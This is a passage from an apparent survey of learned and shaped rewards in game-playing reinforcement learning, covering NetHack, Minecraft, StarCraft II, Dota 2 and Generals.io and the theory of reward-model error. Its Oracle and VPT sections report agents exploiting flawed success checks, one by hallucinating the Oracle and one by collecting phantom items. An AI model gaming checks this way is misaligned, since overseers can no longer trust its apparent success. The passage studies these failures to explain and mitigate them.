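Still, Motif's reward worked even after a 700-point limit removed all the best play from the recordings. T-REX has to learn from the games what good play looks like, but Motif gets that knowledge from the language model, so its recordings only need to include enough different messages for the language model to judge. Even clumsy play produces messages about doors opening and monsters dying. The recordings also came from ten stages of training, so they covered the range between clumsy and competent play that was missing from the data for McKinney and colleagues' simulated runner. This may be one reason Motif's fixed reward model could train new agents from scratch.

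However, the language model has to know the game. When the team asked FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model, about NetHack, its answer described the game as a first-person shooter. On a task that required reaching the third dungeon level, agents were more successful with rewards from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model than with those from the 13- and 7-billion versions. Llama's rewards were still useful without the hint about monsters, gold and stairs, but the agent scored lower. Llama's judgements also had flaws, including a bias towards longer messages.

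The hint in the prompt affected the agent's behavior. Compared with a prompt without a hint, a hint to collect gold led the agent to collect 106% more of it, a hint to fight led to 150% more kills, and a hint to descend led to 17% more descents. The combat hint also raised the reward for attacking the pet, which the default prompt had discouraged.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

The Oracle is a character who lives several levels down. In the NetHack task named after her, the agent receives a reward of 50 for standing next to her and nothing before that. Previous agents had made no real progress on it without human demonstrations. With the task's reward and the learned reward together, Motif's agent succeeded in about 30% of games. (Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such surprises, put the figure at 40%.)

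When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appears. This is a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse. The agent now hallucinates, and the game displays monsters as random other characters.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
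4. Stay alive until the game happens to display that monster as the Oracle.

The success check was based on which character appeared to be next to the agent, not which one was really there, so it counted the hallucination as a success and gave the agent the reward.

Agents trained on the task's reward alone never found its loophole, because they lacked the skill to survive for so long and had no reason to eat a mold. The learned reward gave them that skill. It may also have taught them to eat corpses, since messages asking whether to eat a corpse were among those it scored highest, but Klissarov and colleagues don't test that connection. They call the general problem "misalignment by composition", where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to unwanted behaviour together.

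The agent exploited an error in the game's reward, whereas the Atari agents exploited errors in the frozen reward models. Nobody had noticed the error because weaker agents could not reach it, and the learned reward made this agent competent enough to do so. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of loopholes just because earlier algorithms found none.

The team then corrected the task so that success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Motif's agent still succeeded in some games, though less often than before. With the learned reward alone, it did only slightly better than the other methods. So the combination helped agents find the real Oracle, but less than the original success rate suggested.

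Rewording the prompt also removed the behaviour, even on the uncorrected task. The new prompt had almost the same meaning, but it called the two texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which was more likely to show improvement, and told Llama to comment on its uncertainty. An agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle. On the ordinary score task, the two prompts led to similar results.

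The second prompt should not be treated as a fix, because its wording doesn't mention hallucination and the researchers could not have predicted its effect by reading it. Small differences in Llama's choices changed the reward slightly, and training turned this into a completely different strategy. Someone had to look at the games to learn which strategy the agent was using, because a high success rate would not have shown this.

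### Learning progress from experts

In *Learning About Progress From Experts*, Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023) also built a reward from a large body of outside data, but their data came from strong human players. A public NetHack server had recorded 14 years of games, without the players' actions or any rewards. Because the quality varied widely and some players were simple programs, the team kept only the ten best players' games, which left 16,478 sessions and about 184 million steps.

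They ranked players with a community formula that favours variety. A player's first win with a character type counts 1, the second counts 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Three wins with the same character type are worth about 1.83, while one win with each of three types is worth 3. The selected players therefore covered many ways of playing well, which was useful because the agent had to play a random character type each time.

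The reward model looks at two screens from the same game and predicts how many steps apart they are and which came first. Since games can be very long, it predicts the logarithm of one plus the gap. It then converts the answer back to steps, and the agent's reward is

reward = task reward + 0.01 × predicted steps between the screen 8 steps ago and the current one

Suppose the agent has just found a staircase in 8 steps, and a change like this typically takes 20 steps in expert games. The agent receives a reward of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. If it wanders back to where it was, the predicted number of steps should be near zero or negative.

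This can work even when the demonstrations are poor. In a test on a large empty grid, the demonstrator moved at random 97.5% of the time and towards the goal only 2.5% of the time. Over a long walk, that slight tendency was enough for the model to learn which direction counted as progress. An agent trained with the model's reward took much more direct routes than the demonstrator.

The team had to remove the turn counter from the screen because a model could use it to predict the gap perfectly without learning anything about the game. The method also needs tasks in which later states are better than earlier ones. Bruce and colleagues mention pole balancing as a case where it would fail, because nothing changes when the pole is balanced well.

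On NetHack tasks with sparse rewards, such as reaching the fourth dungeon level or finding the Oracle, the progress reward succeeded where most other methods struggled. On four tasks, competing methods earned nothing. But on the two tasks with dense rewards, one for score and one for revealing new parts of the map, the progress reward did about as well as the others.

Motif, by contrast, greatly improved the score. The studies used different learning algorithms and different sets of actions, so the comparison is loose. One likely reason for the difference is that the rewards encourage different behaviour. Bruce and colleagues observed that their agents pursued progress much more aggressively than the experts and played recklessly where people were careful. The score already rewards hurrying downstairs, so a second reward for speed adds little. Motif's reward favoured survival, which the score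 does little to reward. Expert recordings contain plenty of careful play, but a model that measures only elapsed time cannot directly reward it.

On the Oracle task, data from the top ten players worked better than larger datasets from more players, though the larger datasets did well on the score task. Bruce and colleagues think the top ten players' data offered the best balance between the amount of data and coverage of the early game, where all of their tasks take place.

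### The trouble with NetHack's score

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (Matthews, D'Oro and colleagues, 2026) explains why a higher score doesn't necessarily bring an agent closer to winning NetHack. New monsters keep appearing on every level, including the easy first ones, and each kill earns points. An agent that can survive on those early levels can collect points indefinitely, whereas going deeper puts it at risk. Since the score has no upper limit, an agent that maximised it perfectly would never finish the game. Human players often avoid killing monsters, because gaining experience brings out more dangerous ones later.

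This seems to conflict with Motif's finding that score-trained agents rush downstairs. Both findings could be true of agents at different skill levels. An agent that will die soon earns more by descending for the points that new levels give, while one that can survive for a long time earns more by staying where the monsters are weak.

The paper proposes rewarding exploration instead, with a fixed reward for each new map tile the agent sees. This reward is even denser than the score, but the number of tiles is finite. An agent that has seen everything on one level must go to another to earn more, so in theory it would eventually reach the end. A bonus for winning would then give it a reason to finish. In practice, agents trained this way got significantly further down.

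Motif's learned reward raised the score, but part of what it taught agents was to kill more monsters and stay alive, which they would also need to do to farm points. Its success on tasks that required reaching the third and fourth levels is better evidence of real progress, because agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded at them.

### Longer training and better interfaces

Motif's learned reward still helped NetHack agents after long training. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) built Motif's reward model from the original code and data and trained agents for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks per run. Agents with this reward outscored agents trained on the score alone.

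The highest-scoring agent tested combined Motif with a new learning method. In this method, a controller switches between two policies, one trained to raise the score and the other to restore health, and decides how long each one runs. Motif's reward was added to the score policy. Switching was essential, as a single policy trained on a weighted sum of score and health did no better than one trained on score alone. A reward for health discourages fighting because the agent loses health in fights, so one fixed weight makes the agent either too timid or too careless. The controller can instead reserve the health policy for when the agent is hurt.

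*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further and uses exploration as the main reward. It adds four handwritten auxiliary rewards, for going back up a level, wearing better armour, eating, and gaining experience. A controller chooses a weight for each reward, including the one for exploration, and can change the weights many times during a game. The reward for going up can help because the dungeon has side branches, and an agent that always descends can miss their entrances.

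After 40 billion steps, this agent explored more than ordinary agents trained with or without the extra rewards. It was the only one that often visited both the Gnomish Mines, a side branch near the top, and the Oracle in the main dungeon. The ordinary agent without extra rewards entered the Mines in fewer than half of its games. The new agent's performance generally rose as the team added rewards, while the earlier method, which can follow only one reward at a time, got worse. The team would have had to test 81 combinations with five runs each to find good fixed weights by trial and error, which would have taken too much compute.

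These auxiliary rewards are handwritten. None of these studies combines Motif's reward with the exploration reward, so it is unclear whether knowledge from a language model would still add much to a better environment reward.

Some of the difficulty in NetHack has little to do with rewards. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that many agents could not see the menus they had opened or the contents of their own packs. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when language models play the game directly. They tested 14 models without any NetHack training, first with single keystrokes and then with 78 ready-made skills such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. With skills, the average depth reached increased from level 1.19 to 2.88. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached level 4 in 3% of games with keystrokes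 and in 84% with skills.

With skills, the 14 models averaged about 2% on a scale that estimates progress through NetHack from human records. Even GPT-5 with skills was far from finishing the game. In April 2026, Matthews and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only humans had ever beaten it.

### Scoring Minecraft videos against a sentence

Minecraft players gather materials, make tools and build whatever they like in a world made of blocks. The game has no single goal and no equivalent of NetHack's messages, but people have posted enormous numbers of narrated Minecraft videos online. Fan, Wang and colleagues used these videos to train MineCLIP, which they introduced in *MineDojo* (2022).

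MineCLIP has one network that turns a short video clip into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a sentence. Training brings a clip's numbers close to those of the words spoken at the time and pushes them away from those of other clips' words. A researcher can then describe a task in a sentence, such as shearing a sheep, and use the match between the sentence and the agent's last 16 frames as a reward:

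reward = max(P − 1/N, 0)

P is the probability that MineCLIP assigns to the task's sentence out of N sentences, and 1/N is the probability from a random guess. With ten sentences and P = 0.4, the reward is 0.3. If the clip matches the task no better than chance, the reward is zero. The reward gives the agent frequent feedback without any demonstrations of the task, and the same model can score many tasks.

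Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP's reward with dense rewards they wrote by hand for each task, using in-game information such as the distance to an animal. Agents trained with MineCLIP succeeded at hunting a cow about 84% of the time, compared with 48% for the handwritten reward. At shearing a sheep, they succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 52%. Agents rewarded only for completing the task almost never succeeded at either. A reward learned from general video can therefore replace much of the work of writing rewards by hand, but a programmer who knows the task can sometimes write a much better one.

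MineCLIP also provided both the reward and the measure of success for tasks that are hard to check with a program, such as digging a hole. Its success judgments closely matched human labels in a separate check, but an agent trained to maximize MineCLIP's reward may find behaviors that MineCLIP wrongly counts as successes.

Minecraft has a case similar to NetHack's hallucinated Oracle. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained an agent called VPT (Video PreTraining) by behavioural cloning on a large collection of online videos. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so a second model, trained on a small labelled set, inferred them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make increasingly advanced tools, rewarding it for each new item in its inventory.

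Dharna and colleagues report that if a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory without the player having made it. The item is useless, but the reward counted it. The agent learned to collect these phantom items, so it never had the real crafting table it needed to make a pickaxe.

The problem did not occur when the team started from a version trained further on only the first few minutes of human games. Players constantly make crafting tables and simple tools in those minutes, so this version already had a strong tendency to make them properly. An agent that can make real tools can then earn larger rewards that phantom items would block. The researchers offered this explanation as a hypothesis, but it suggests that good coverage of the crucial early steps can matter more than the size of the dataset.

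### Reward learning and cloning in the BASALT contests

The BASALT contests, which began in 2021, were designed for tasks whose rewards are hard to write down. Entrants received human demonstrations and a short description of each of four Minecraft tasks, including finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall and building a house in the style of a village. Human judges watched pairs of videos of the results and chose the better one.

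The winning teams in 2021 and 2022 both combined components trained on human data with handwritten rules about what to do and when. Neither relied on a learned reward, although the competition's conditions seem ideal for learning one from human comparisons and the organisers hoped to encourage such methods. In 2022, entrants could also start from VPT and fine-tune it by cloning the demonstrations, which gave their agents reasonable movement and tool use without reinforcement learning. Human players remained clearly better than the agents.

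The contests show what worked for small teams with limited time, but they weren't controlled comparisons. Cloning let the teams avoid reinforcement learning, which is slow and takes a lot of computing power in Minecraft. The teams differed in how much they programmed by hand, so their rankings don't show whether a learned reward would have beaten cloning with the same recordings and more computing power.

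## Extra rewards in StarCraft II and Generals.io

Unlike the small teams in the BASALT contests, some research groups have trained agents for weeks or months on strategy games with far more situations than any set of recordings could cover. With that much training, an agent might discover on its own what an auxiliary reward would have taught it.

The best evidence comes from StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io, and very little of it involves learned reward models. In StarCraft II, the extra rewards were distances that a program computed from human replays. The Dota 2 and Generals.io teams wrote theirs by hand. Such rewards can still encourage the wrong behavior, but they avoid the mistakes a neural network can make about unfamiliar states. In Generals.io, agents trained with a handwritten reward were clearly stronger than agents trained without it after one day, but their lead was smaller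 after two. An agent that trained for a week without the handwritten reward beat the two strongest human players.

### AlphaStar's use of human replays

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies on a map they can only partly see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent that chose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. The environment reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it came only after thousands of actions.

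This makes new strategies hard to find. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. To discover that aircraft are useful, it must construct the right buildings in the right order and then learn to control the aircraft. At first it loses games it would have won with ground units, so training pushes it back toward ground units. Human players had already worked out many such strategies, and their replays gave AlphaStar examples of them.

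AlphaStar first learned by behavioural cloning from 971,000 replays, all by players in the top 22%. It then trained on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. With no reinforcement learning, the resulting agents had an average rating of 3,699 on StarCraft II's public ladder, above 84% of human players.

During reinforcement learning, the team rewarded the agent for following a strategy from a human game:

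1. A program picks a replay and notes the player's *build order*, which is the first 20 buildings and units. It also notes which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in the game.
2. The agent receives this summary as an extra input and plays a game.
3. The program compares the two build orders by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. For the rest of the summary, it counts the entries that differ.
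4. The agent earns more reward the closer it stays to the human's strategy.

For example, suppose the human built a barracks, a refinery, a factory and a starport, which produces aircraft. An agent that builds everything but the refinery is at distance 1, while one that builds three barracks is at distance 3. The first agent earns more of this reward even if it loses the game, so it keeps practising with aircraft.

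Each of these rewards was active only 25% of the time, and the agent kept a separate value estimate for each. Some of the training also left out the summary and let the agent choose its own strategy. The agent played its matches against people without the summary too.

The replays also influenced the agent through a penalty, used throughout training, that grew as its action probabilities moved away from the clone's. Unlike the strategy reward, which concerned what the agent built over a whole game, this penalty applied to every decision.

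### What each use of human data added

Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts in a simplified setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. They added one use of human data at a time:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
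| The same, with the strategy summary and its rewards | 1,540 |

The agent without human data rated far below the "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. Starting from the clone made the biggest difference. Reinforcement learning without the penalty raised the clone's rating by only 84 points, and adding the penalty raised it by another 380. Without the penalty, the agent may have forgotten much of the variety in human play before it could use that variety.

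The strategy summary and its rewards added 140 rating points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 59% of games under the paper's rating formula. The team added both at once, so the test doesn't show how much the rewards contributed. Some of the gain could have come from telling the agent which strategy to play. Adding opponents that specialised in finding weaknesses raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gain about twice as large.

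These runs also stopped early, at ten billion steps. That would take a little over two days at the training speed that Vinyals and colleagues report, while the final agents trained for 44 days. The table therefore can't show whether an agent without replays would eventually have caught up. The test opponents had also learned with the help of human strategies, which may have put an agent with no experience of those strategies at a disadvantage.

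After the full 44 days of training, AlphaStar's ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked human players. This was a landmark in 2019, but it came from a combination of human data, varied opponents and a lot of computing power.

### Handwritten rewards in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes compete in matches that last about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent trained mainly by playing against itself. After ten months of training, it beat the world champions 2–0.

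The team wrote a table of rewards at the start, based on its knowledge of the game, and made only small changes later. Each hero received 5 for winning, lost 1 for dying, and received 0.006 for each piece of gold. A hero therefore received 6 for a thousand pieces of gold, more than for winning the match. To limit such effects, the team subtracted the other side's average reward, so that only an advantage counted. It also reduced every reward by 40% for each ten minutes of play, except the reward for winning. After 30 minutes, a hero received only about 1.3 for a thousand pieces of gold.

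Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantee doesn't apply. For example, when a hero lost its gold, the agent kept the reward for collecting it, but under potential-based shaping it would have lost that reward too. The handwritten rewards could therefore have changed which strategy was best.

The team also ran a small test that rewarded the agent only for the result of the match. They lengthened its planning horizon from three minutes to an hour so that early decisions could receive credit for a distant win. The agent surprised them by reaching a skill rating of 155. On this scale, random play rates 0, a hand-programmed opponent rates about 100, and an 8-point lead means winning roughly 80% of games. But the agent needed much more practice than one trained with the handwritten rewards. It also seemed weaker early in a match,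 although it had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

The version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions had a rating of 254. So an agent can learn to play Dota 2 reasonably well from wins and losses alone, but the test was too small to show whether ten months of such training would have produced a champion.

### A shaped agent in Generals.io

Generals.io is a browser strategy game much simpler than StarCraft II. Two players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. Territory and captured castles produce troops. Players see only their own squares and those next to them, but a scoreboard shows both sides' total land and army size.

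Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, began with 347,000 human replays and kept 16,320. They dropped very long games, games from older versions, and games without a highly rated player, because agents learned better from the smaller set. After three hours of cloning, their agent could beat mediocre players but was easy to exploit. They then trained it against copies of itself, adding a reward based on this potential:

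Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles

Each term compares the two players on a logarithmic scale from −1 to 1. If the scale reaches 1 when one army is 1.6 times the size of the other, an army of 120 against 100 gives log 1.2 / log 1.6, or about 0.39, which adds 0.12 to the potential. An agent gains reward as it pulls ahead and loses that reward if its lead disappears.

The agent trained with reward shaping won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the version trained without it. The unshaped agent had settled on gathering a large army and attacking, which experienced players could defend against. The shaped agent built up an advantage first and took fewer risks.

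A potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but neither agent had reached it. An agent trained against several earlier versions beat the shaped agent in 70.2% of games. The potential had changed which imperfect strategy the shaped agent learned in the time available.

The shaped agent's 71.9% win rate against the unshaped agent probably exaggerates how much stronger it was in general. Against the original clone, the shaped agent won 73.6% of games and the unshaped agent won 68.8%, a much smaller difference. The shaped agent's careful play may be especially effective against the unshaped agent's reckless play. The margin of error on the 71.9%, about two percentage points, also covers only luck in the games between these two agents, not how differently the agents might have turned out if the team had repeated the training.

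### Superhuman play from wins and losses

A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) dropped both the human replays and the shaping. Its agent received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and trained only against its current self. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it played on the public ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it beat the 2025 agent in 22 of 23 games, losing once because of a connection failure.

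The agent still needed help with the sparse reward. When two generals are far apart, an agent making random moves almost never captures one, and Straka and colleagues found that training directly on such maps was ineffective. They started with the generals only two to six steps apart and increased the distance in five stages. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of its games against a random player. Designing this curriculum took some knowledge of the game, but it changed only the starting positions and left the reward the same.

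The contest between the two agents doesn't show whether shaping helped, because the new agent also had a different network, a faster simulator and far more training. To test shaping separately, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents on 18-by-18 boards, each on one GPU. Four received a reward only for the win or loss, and four also received a potential-based reward for land and army. Everything else was the same, including the curriculum.

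The shaped agents were slightly behind at first. After 24 hours, they led by about 150 Elo and won 75% of direct games against the others. After 48 hours, the average lead had shrunk to about 90 Elo, and they won 65% of direct games.

The shaped agents' lead varied widely between runs. Each shaped agent had an unshaped counterpart with the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. After 48 hours, the leads in the four pairs were +2, −1, +152 and +219 Elo, so the benefit of shaping had disappeared in two pairs and remained large in the other two. The average lead of about 90 Elo has a standard error of about 55, so the true lead could be much smaller or larger.

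Straka and colleagues measured a smaller advantage at 48 hours than at 24, and they hypothesize that it would keep shrinking with more training. Their final agent trained on about 40 billion game turns, roughly 15 times as many as the agents in the test, but they didn't train a shaped agent for as long.

The gap might not close completely, because the final agent played on larger boards, where wins may be harder to find and shaping could stay useful for longer. But the final agent also used a technique that the test left out, which trains only on the quarter of moves that turned out most unlike what the agent expected. In a separate test, keeping between a quarter and three-quarters of the moves improved agents by 150 to 250 Elo after 24 hours. With that improvement, shaping might have had less to add. Several full-length shaped runs would settle the question, but each would take 672 GPU-hours.

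### Dense and sparse rewards in small StarCraft battles

Recent StarCraft results show that a dense reward can matter a lot when training is short. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used small battles between fixed groups of units, without the resource gathering and building of the full game. They trained teams of agents for about two million steps with QMIX, a standard method for cooperative games, both with and without frequent rewards during the battle.

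The researchers also had an AI coding agent read the game's source code and write a program to control the units. The agent could test and revise its program over at most 1,600 battles. In the sparse version, the researchers removed the dense rewards from the code the agent read. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

| Battle | QMIX, dense | QMIX, sparse | Written program, dense | Written program, sparse |
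|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 Marines against 9 Marines | 95% | 0% | 85% | 56% |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Corridor | 0% | 0% | 99% | 100% |

QMIX never won with the sparse reward, even in the battle where it won 95% of the time with the dense one. It also failed on Corridor with the dense reward. But QMIX trained for only two million steps, and the final Generals.io agent trained on about 20,000 times as many turns, so these failures don't conflict with that agent's success.

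The written programs depended much less on the reward because the coding agent could work out useful tactics from the rules. In one battle, its program had the Stalkers retreat between shots when enemy Zealots came close and had its own Zealots attack the same enemy. Knowledge of the rules can thus partly replace a dense reward, though the drop from 85% to 56% in the Marine battle suggests that it can't always replace it fully.

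### Trading human data and shaping for compute

The two Generals.io agents are the clearest example of this tradeoff. The 2025 agent used 16,320 human games, reward shaping with a handwritten potential function, and about 39 hours on one GPU, and it reached the top 25 on the ladder. The 2026 agent used no human games or shaping, but it took about 17 times as many GPU-hours on a newer type of GPU. Better methods, as well as the extra computing time, contributed to its improvement over the 2025 agent.

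Fast simulation made this approach practical. On one GPU, the new Generals.io simulator could run more than 40 million turns a second, although training itself was much slower. StarCraft II takes far more compute to run. Each AlphaStar agent learned from 16,000 simultaneous matches, run on the equivalent of about 150 large processors. Replacing human replays with more practice in such a game could take a great deal of compute, and the Generals.io result doesn't show that it would work. The replays also gave AlphaStar whole strategies, which a potential based on land and army can't provide.

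Shaping can substitute for some training. The potential in the controlled test used only two totals from the scoreboard and no demonstrations, yet it gave agents a large lead after a day of training. A team with only a day to train has good reason to use it. The benefit after a week is uncertain, but a potential-based reward at least doesn't need to be faded out to protect the final policy, as some of the Atari bonuses did.

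A learned reward would have to improve on these simpler options enough to justify the extra work and errors it brings. Even with nearly a million replays, Vinyals and colleagues used cloning, a penalty and simple distance measures instead of fitting a reward model. A learned reward has less to offer in games like these, where designers can already read useful signs of progress from the game, than in games where nobody knows how to specify them.

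## What theory says about the number and coverage of demonstrations

Many of the reward models in the earlier cases were accurate on their own data but failed once an agent trained on them. A little algebra shows how this can happen and why more demonstrations of the same kind may not help.

### Small average error, large regret

Write J(π) for the true average return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for the average return according to the reward model. The regret of the learned policy splits into three parts:

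regret = [J(best) − Ĵ(best)] + [Ĵ(best) − Ĵ(learned)] + [Ĵ(learned) − J(learned)]

If training succeeds, no policy has a higher Ĵ than the learned one, so the middle bracket is zero or negative. Each outer bracket is at most the model's average absolute error over that policy's play. Therefore

regret ≤ error under the best policy + error under the learned policy

In a game with many moves, each error is a discounted sum over the moves. The bound doesn't include the model's error on its training data.

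Suppose a game has one move and two actions. Action A is worth 0.8, and the reward model scores it correctly. Action B is worth 0, but the model scores it 1. If B makes up 0.1% of the data, the average error on the data is only 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Yet the agent picks B every time and gets 0 instead of 0.8. This loss is consistent with the bound, because the model's error is 0 under the best policy and 1 under the learned one.

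The *coverage ratio* connects 0.001 to 1. It is how often the agent takes an action divided by how often the action appears in the data. For B the ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. In general, the error under a policy is at most its largest coverage ratio times the average error on the data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a related bound for language models:

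error under the policy ≤ √(average squared ratio) × √(mean squared error)

Both averages are over the training data. In the example, the average squared ratio is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000 and the mean squared error is 0.001, so the bound is again 1.

The ratios multiply over a long game. If an agent is twice as likely as the recorded players to make each of ten particular moves, it plays the whole sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often. If the agent takes an action that never appears in the data, as with the missing folds in poker, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

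More data from the same source leaves B's ratio at 1,000. It can help only by reducing the error on B, and 1,000 recorded moves have a 37% chance of including no B at all. The agent is guaranteed to choose A if the model's average error is below 0.0008. For B to score at least as high as A, the errors on the two actions must add up to at least 0.8, and the average error is smallest when all of that error is on B, which gives 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. The threshold depends on how rare the rarest action is. If B made up one in a million recorded moves, the average error would have to be below 0.0000008, which would be very hard to check.

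New labels on the agent's own play reduce the ratio itself. If the agent chooses B half the time while it is still learning, B makes up about half of the next batch, and the ratio for that batch is at most 2. The frozen reward models in Atari received no such labels.

The bound can also be too gloomy, because it counts potential-based differences from the true reward as errors even though they cause no regret.

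### Keeping the agent near the data

Researchers can also control the coverage ratio by limiting how far the agent moves from the recorded play. If the agent can take each action at most ten times as often as the recorded players did, it chooses B at most 1% of the time. Its true average is then at least 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, compared with 0.7992 for the recorded players. The limit prevents a large loss but also restricts improvement. If B had been the better action, the agent could still have chosen it only 1% of the time.

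A penalty for drifting, like the one AlphaStar's team used, is a softer limit. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the policy that results from ideal training with a standard penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. In the example, the odds of B against A become (0.001/0.999) × exp(0.2β). With β = 10, the agent picks B 0.7% of the time. With β = 50, it picks B 96% of the time. For the agent to pick B less than 1% of the time at β = 50, B would have to make up less than about one in two million of the original moves. A penalty therefore makes rare errors harmless only if it is strong enough for the size of those errors, and researchers generally don't know that size.

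Small changes in action probabilities can also lead to very different games. An agent might copy the recorded player everywhere except at one early junction, then spend the rest of the game in a part of the maze that no recording shows. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore penalises changes in which states and actions the agent visits. In tests with flawed rewards, this penalty improved true performance in every environment.

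The paper also proves a lower limit on how much the true reward improves, provided that the learned and true rewards correlate on the original policy's play. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the penalty's strength as σ√(1 − c²), where σ is the spread of the learned reward and c is its correlation with the true reward. The strength is 0.44σ for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14σ for 0.99. Setting it correctly requires knowing c, which is usually unknown.

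Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask which outputs people should label before training begins. In their simplified model, one output is good and the rest are bad, but the reward model overrates all the bad ones. Each label corrects only the output it belongs to. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, which together make up 0.1% of what the original policy produces. By their theorem, even after people labeled 71,000 ordinary outputs, there would be at least a 95% chance that enough errors remained for strong training on the corrected reward to produce bad outputs at least 11% of the time, and nearly always if the penalty were weak enough.

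Their alternative devotes more of the labels to outputs that a trained policy might come to favour. About 1,540 labels are then enough to correct every bad output with 95% probability. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the current model's, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues admit researchers typically can't verify.

### Finding every reward that fits

Some theorists try to estimate the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function that makes the expert's play optimal, rather than choose one of these functions arbitrarily.

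Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that the number of expert samples this requires grows at least in proportion to the number of states. For the game with 20 yes/no features, that means on the order of a million samples. The result holds even when the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state.

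It also holds in a *linear MDP*, a game in which the rewards and the chances of each next state are weighted sums of d known features. If the learner knows the expert's policy, the number of practice games needed to estimate the set of rewards that fit the expert's behavior depends on d, not on the number of states. Otherwise, the learner can't tell what the expert would do in unseen states, which leaves open which rewards fit.

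Lazzati and colleagues then relax the goal. Instead of finding the whole set, they measure how badly any proposed reward fits:

incompatibility = best possible return under the reward − expert's return under the reward

They illustrate this with an expert who always chooses a muffin over a cake or a bad soup. The last two columns of the table show what an agent trained on each reward would choose and how much true reward it would lose.

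| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Incompatibility | Agent's choice | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | Muffin | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | Cake | 0.01 |
| Candidate 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Soup | 2 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | Soup | 2 |

The measure correctly rejects candidate 2, but candidates 1 and 3 look equally good. An agent trained on candidate 3 would choose the soup. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations can't separate these two rewards, because the expert only ever eats the muffin.

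Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the expert's return from recordings and the best possible return from its own exploration. In a linear MDP, it needs on the order of H³d/ε² expert games, ignoring constants and logarithms, where H is the number of moves in a game and ε is the allowed error in the incompatibility. Without the linear structure, the number of states times the number of actions replaces d. With a million states, four actions and d = 20, linear structure reduces this bound by a factor of about 200,000. Lazzati and colleagues say the linear assumption is too strong for many real applications, and they leave experiments to later work.

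### How many demonstrations imitation needs

An agent that only has to match the expert doesn't need to identify the expert's reward. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) bound how far three kinds of learner may fall short of the expert's return. In their bounds, S is the number of states, H is the number of moves in a game and N is the number of expert games. Each move earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the expert's policy is deterministic. The table omits constant factors, and its example has 100 states, 100 moves per game and 100,000 expert games.

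| Learner | Bound on lost return | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clones the recordings | SH²/N | 10 |
| Can ask the expert during its own play | SH²/N | 10 |
| Has recordings and knows exactly how the game responds to every move | SH^1.5/N | 1 |

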